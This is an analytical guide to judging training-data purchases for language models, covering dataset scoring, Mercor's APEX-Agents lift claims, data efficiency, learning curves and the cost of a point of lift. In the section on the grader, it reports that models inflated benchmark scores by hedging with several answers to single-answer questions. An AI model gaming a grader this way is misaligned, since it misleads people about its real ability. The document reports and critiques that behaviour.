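The best-supported use of a score is to find data that resembles the target task. A developer can use distance to a good dataset to eliminate off-topic candidates, and similarity to sample tasks to pick examples from a large pool. Response length may help rank maths datasets if the supplier hasn't padded the solutions, but it should not be used to choose between coding datasets. The evidence gives no reason to prefer clear prompts or high perplexity. Gradient scores with a redundancy penalty could help a developer choose a combination of overlapping datasets, but the evidence so far is mostly small differences.

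Even a score that predicts lift only moderately well can save training runs if the developer uses it only to discard weak candidates. Suppose a developer has 20 datasets and drops the ten with the lowest scores. The table shows roughly how often this would discard the best dataset, and how many datasets the developer would have to train on to have an 80% chance of confirming that the score predicts lift at all. It assumes that scores and lifts are normally distributed.

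| Correlation between score and lift | Chance of dropping the best dataset | Training runs to confirm the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 0.4 | 21% | 47 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 10 |

The last column comes from

runs = 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and r is the correlation. A strong score is therefore easy to confirm on a small model, while a weak one may take more runs than it would ever save.

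The datasets in such a check should all be on the topic the developer cares about, and should include some with low scores, because the top scorers alone may span too narrow a range to reveal a relationship between score and lift. Noise in the measured lifts also hides the relationship. If true lifts have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, even a score that predicts true lift perfectly will have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the measured lifts. A low correlation in a noisy check is therefore not enough to reject a score.

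The grouping method of Necula and colleagues takes fewer runs to test a score that picks examples. The developer trains on the low-, middle- and high-scoring groups and on a random sample, all with the same number of response tokens, and repeats each run with a second seed. These eight runs can reveal a large effect. If the high-scoring group doesn't beat the random sample on the development set, the developer has no reason to pay for the scoring.

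*TuneAhead* (2026) offers a middle option between scoring and full training by combining features of the dataset with signals from the first part of a training run. This may catch problems that can't be seen in the text, though the paper notes that fine-tuning can change direction late in a run. Checking any score on one model and domain does not validate it for another. For example, the same long solutions that improved Bielik-11B's reasoning made PLLuM-8B worse.

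## Judging a lift claim and deciding what to buy

Buyers often have to judge data by a lift the seller measured. In January 2026 Mercor, which sells training data, published such a measurement with Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses. In *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report using RL to train the open model GLM 4.6 on 874 expert-written tasks from 50 simulated workplaces. Pass@1 on the APEX-Agents benchmark nearly doubled from 3.8%, and the corporate law score tripled. Performance rose almost in a straight line during training, so they expected more data to raise it further.

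Mercor also built the benchmark. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, split evenly between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The model has to search an average of 166 files per workplace to answer a question or produce a document. A judging model checks the result against a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

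### How much the model gained

A score of 3.8% is about 18 tasks out of 480, so doubling it adds about 18 more. In the least favourable case, the trained model would solve 36 tasks that the starting model had failed and fail all 18 that the starting model had solved. McNemar's test would still give a p-value of about 0.02, so the trained model is very probably better at these tasks than GLM 4.6. Foody and colleagues mention retraining to check fixes but don't say how many runs they made, so a buyer can't tell how typical the result is.

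The gain is probably concentrated in law. If the starting model, GLM 4.6, had solved six tasks in each profession, tripling its law score would add 12 tasks, at least two-thirds of the overall gain. The share would be higher if GLM 4.6 started out strongest in law, as Kimi K2 Thinking did. Vidgen and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, solved 4.0% of tasks overall, with 8.0% in law but only 1.2% in banking. A buyer who wants a banking agent should look at the banking score alone.

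The held-out design is sound but limited. No task or workplace from the benchmark appears in the training set, and Applied Compute set aside two workplaces per profession for validation. But the training and test tasks have the same maker, cover the same three professions and use the same style of grading, so the result shows transfer only to new workplaces of the same kind. Applied Compute also used benchmark scores to choose the starting model and tracked them during training, which makes the benchmark slightly less independent than a final test should be.

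Foody and colleagues don't describe a search for training tasks that nearly copy benchmark tasks. The benchmark has 42 tasks on discounted cash flow, a standard way to value a company, and a training task could easily use the same calculation with different figures. Such overlap would matter little to a bank that wants that calculation, but a buyer with other work in mind should ask for the search.

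### The control, the harness and the grader

As in Surge AI's coding study, the only control was the untrained model, so the result doesn't show that Mercor's tasks are better than free ones. Some of the lift also comes from the training recipe. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a later guide to training on similar tasks, reports that changing how the training loss was averaged raised a smaller model's score by 3.9 points with the same data, as much as the whole January lift. Mercor concludes that data mattered more than the algorithm, because training as a whole added 10 to 12 points, but that gain includes the algorithm's effect.

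Differences in harness can also distort the measured lift. Foody and colleagues don't name the harness they used in January. In a footnote to the February follow-up, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say they ran the untrained models in one harness and the trained models in a simpler one. They note that the first harness often improves scores, in which case the mismatch would understate the lift, but the effect could differ for a particular model. Harness changes can also have a large effect. Mercor later repaired faults such as missing Python packages and a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. These and other harness changes raised an untrained Qwen model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%.

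Some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the step limit. Kimi K2 Thinking ran out of steps in 29.8% of its attempts on APEX-Agents. If it had finished those attempts and passed them as often as the others, its score would have risen from 4.0% to 5.7% (4.0/0.702). Training also changed how the February model worked. Its starting model, GLM 4.7, ran code in only 19% of attempts and often failed to open the right documents. After training, it ran code in 98% of attempts, and the average number of steps fell from 72 to 43. A prompt telling the untrained model to search the files and run code might have produced part of this change. Foody and colleagues mention comparisons with optimised prompts in January, and a buyer needs to know the lift over the best of those prompts.

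The grader also rewarded hedging. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report discovering in July that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The criteria checked only whether the right answer was present. When a new judge gave hedged answers no credit, some older models' pass@1 fell by more than 20%. Training on criteria of this kind could teach a model to hedge. The February model's final answers were three times as long as GLM 4.7's, but this is weak evidence of hedging, because GLM 4.7 often just replied that it couldn't find the files. Regrading the saved answers with the new judge would settle whether hedging raised the February model's score.

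### The seller's interest

Mercor owns the benchmark and sells training tasks, and its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* confirms that the same network of experts builds both. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that one way the company sets prices is to start from what a place on a leaderboard is worth to the customer and work back to a price per task. A rising score on Mercor's own leaderboard therefore helps sell the data.

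The figures may still be right, and Mercor released the model weights, training script and test records for its September runs so that others can check them. But these concerns make results on other people's benchmarks more valuable. Robinson (2026) tested the February model on two such benchmarks in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*. The model's score rose from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathlon, averaged over three runs, and from 55.0% to 62.7% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, in a single run. These gains support the claim that Mercor's larger dataset teaches something general, but they don't show the same for the 874 January tasks.

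### What the straight line predicts

The near-linear trend only weakly supports the promise of further gains. It follows one model through a single pass over the data, so each later point reflects both more tasks and more weight updates. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that in RL on maths problems with limited data, the total amount of training mattered more than the number of distinct examples, and moderate repetition worked well. If office tasks behave the same way, a second pass over the 874 tasks might have raised the score about as much as 874 new ones. The same study found that test loss follows a power law, under which each further improvement takes more data than the last. A short stretch of such a curve can look straight when the scores are noisy.

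Mercor did go on to report larger gains with more data:

| Month (2026) | Starting model | Training tasks | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GLM 4.6 | 874 | 3.8% | just under 7.6% |
| February | GLM 4.7 | almost 2,000 | 4.7% (law only) | 26.6% (law only) |
| September | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | 16.1% | 27.3% |

Each row has a different starting model, so the table can't show what the second thousand tasks added. The table also shows why a report should give gains in points instead of ratios. The January score nearly doubled and the September score rose by 70%, yet the September gain was 11.2 points and the January gain was at most 3.8.

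### Gain per example

A result from fewer than 1,000 tasks sounds efficient, and it is tempting to compare datasets by how much each example adds. *OpenDataArena* calls this measure data efficiency:

data efficiency = (score after training − starting score) / number of examples

Suppose 800 examples raise a score by 8 points and 80,000 examples raise it by 30. The small dataset adds 0.01 points per example and the large one about 0.0004, so the small one ranks far higher on lift per example. But it leaves the model 22 points behind, and a buyer can't close that gap by buying the same 800 examples again.

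LIMA and LIMO, two small, carefully chosen datasets, rank near the top for efficiency, but models trained on them often reach lower final scores than models trained on larger datasets. A buyer could miss the harm LIMO did to Llama3.1-8B's maths score, because *OpenDataArena*'s efficiency charts plot only datasets with a positive value. Dividing by size also makes the same loss look smaller for a larger dataset. A dataset of 500 examples that lowers a model's score by 5 points gets −0.01, while one of 50,000 examples that lowers it equally gets −0.0001.

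Even a reliable lift figure would be an average over examples the model has already trained on, but the buyer's next decision depends on how much additional examples would add.

### Training on a quarter, half and all of the data

To estimate the value of the next purchase, a developer can train separate models on a quarter, half and all of the data they have. Here is an invented example with 874 tasks:

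| Tasks | Lift | Added by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 218 | 2.0 | – |
| 437 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 874 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,748 (forecast) | about 4.8 | about 0.8 |

A straight line from zero through the full dataset would predict a lift of 8.0 from 1,748 tasks. The curve predicts 4.8.

The smaller sets should consist of whole workplaces. A random quarter of 874 tasks from 50 workplaces would include about four tasks from each, so the curve would measure the value of adding tasks from familiar workplaces. A new purchase would probably add new workplaces instead. Training for two passes on half the tasks is also a useful comparison. If it works as well as one pass over all the tasks, the second half of the data added no more than repeating the first half did.

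The 0.9-point gain from the last doubling could easily be noise. If each score has a standard error of 0.7 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.0. Mercor found that scores from single passes over the 480 tasks varied by 1 to 3 points, and averaged three passes when comparing recipes.

On some tasks, the score also doesn't improve much until the dataset reaches a certain size. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 50 and 5,000 examples of each of 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering. On some tasks 50 examples produced most of the gain, but on others the score barely moved at first and then jumped as the dataset grew. So if the score barely moves after training on a quarter and then half of the data, that doesn't prove that the whole set will fail to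 raise it.

### Predicting how much data a task needs

Je and Raffel also tried to predict these curves from 32 labelled examples. The developer runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and labels 32 from the 10% on which the model is least confident. The developer then computes the median cosine similarity between the gradients of these 32 examples. The more similar the gradients are, the fewer examples the model should need.

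A regression turns this similarity into a predicted area under the curve, A, which is 1 if the model reaches its best score immediately and near 0 if it improves only at the end. The predicted curve is

share of the possible gain = xᵖ, where p = (1 − A) / A

and x runs from 0 to 1 as the number of examples rises to 5,000 on a logarithmic scale. If A is 0.5, p is 1, and reaching 90% of the gain takes about 2,100 examples. If A is 0.8, p is 0.25, and it takes about 270.

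The predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average. To reach 90% of the target performance, a developer who bought data in steps and retrained each time needed about five extra training runs. A developer who used the prediction needed about one extra run but labelled 701 more examples than necessary. Prediction therefore saves money only if the four training runs it avoids cost more than the 701 extra examples. A run would have to cost over $35,000 if expert tasks cost $200 each, or over $350,000 if they cost $2,000 each.

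Each new model also needs its own regression, and repeating the original experiment for one model would take 210 fine-tuning runs. Predictions were worse on two broad knowledge tests where the model stayed well below human level even with 10,000 examples. Je and Raffel tested only supervised fine-tuning, so buying an RL task set in steps is safer.

### What a point of lift costs

The costs below are illustrative and not what Mercor or Applied Compute paid. At the prices that interviewees gave Barber and Denain, 874 tasks would cost about $175,000 to $1.75 million. Erdil and colleagues estimate compute at $2,400 a task, which would add about $2.1 million. Their estimate assumes that a lab uses each task in five training runs, but the January run made a single pass. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody put the compute cost of a later run at about $500,000 for 1,800 tasks, or $278 a task.

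| Compute per task | Compute for 874 tasks | Total with tasks | Cost per point, for a lift of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $2.1 million | $2.3 to $3.8 million | $0.6 to $1.0 million |
| $278 | $0.24 million | $0.42 to $2.0 million | $0.11 to $0.52 million |

Suppose a company has 100,000 such tasks a year and saves $100 whenever the model completes one. A point of lift is then worth $100,000 a year, and the data pays for itself in one to ten years. This assumes the company can tell which attempts succeeded. With a model that still fails more than 92% of its tasks, checking the work would probably cost more than the model saves.

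The next purchase is worse value. If another 874 tasks add 0.8 points, as in the invented curve, the cost per point is between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, even at the lower compute price.

A buyer should compare these figures with other ways to raise the score. Qwen3.5-397B scored 16.1% in September before any training on Mercor's tasks. That is more than twice GLM 4.6's score after training, although the repaired harness helped Qwen. A company that only needs the work done could rent a stronger model. Bennett and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the tasks in the revised benchmark.

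Before paying for all the tasks, a buyer also benefits from knowing how many the model can learn from. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they want a solve rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Kimi K2 Thinking, which started from about the same score as GLM 4.6, solved only 14.4% of the APEX-Agents tasks at least once in eight attempts. If the 874 training tasks were equally hard for GLM 4.6, a pass-or-fail reward with groups of eight attempts would at first give no signal on about 750 of them. Partial credit and larger groups would recover some of those tasks. A buyer can ask for a random sample of 100 tasks, run the starting model on each several times, and negotiate a price based on the useful share.

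### What a lift report should state

- The exact scores before and after training, with the number of test tasks, the attempts at each and a confidence interval for the difference
- The control, and whether it had the same harness, grader, benchmark version and effort on prompts
- The training method, the amount of data and compute, and the number of training runs, including discarded ones
- What the training and test tasks have in common, how the developer searched for copies, and which decisions depended on test scores
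- The share of attempts that the model failed to finish, before and after training
- Results on outside benchmarks and on abilities that might have got worse
- The lift from a quarter and half of the data
- The price of the data, and who built the benchmark, ran the tests and profits from the result
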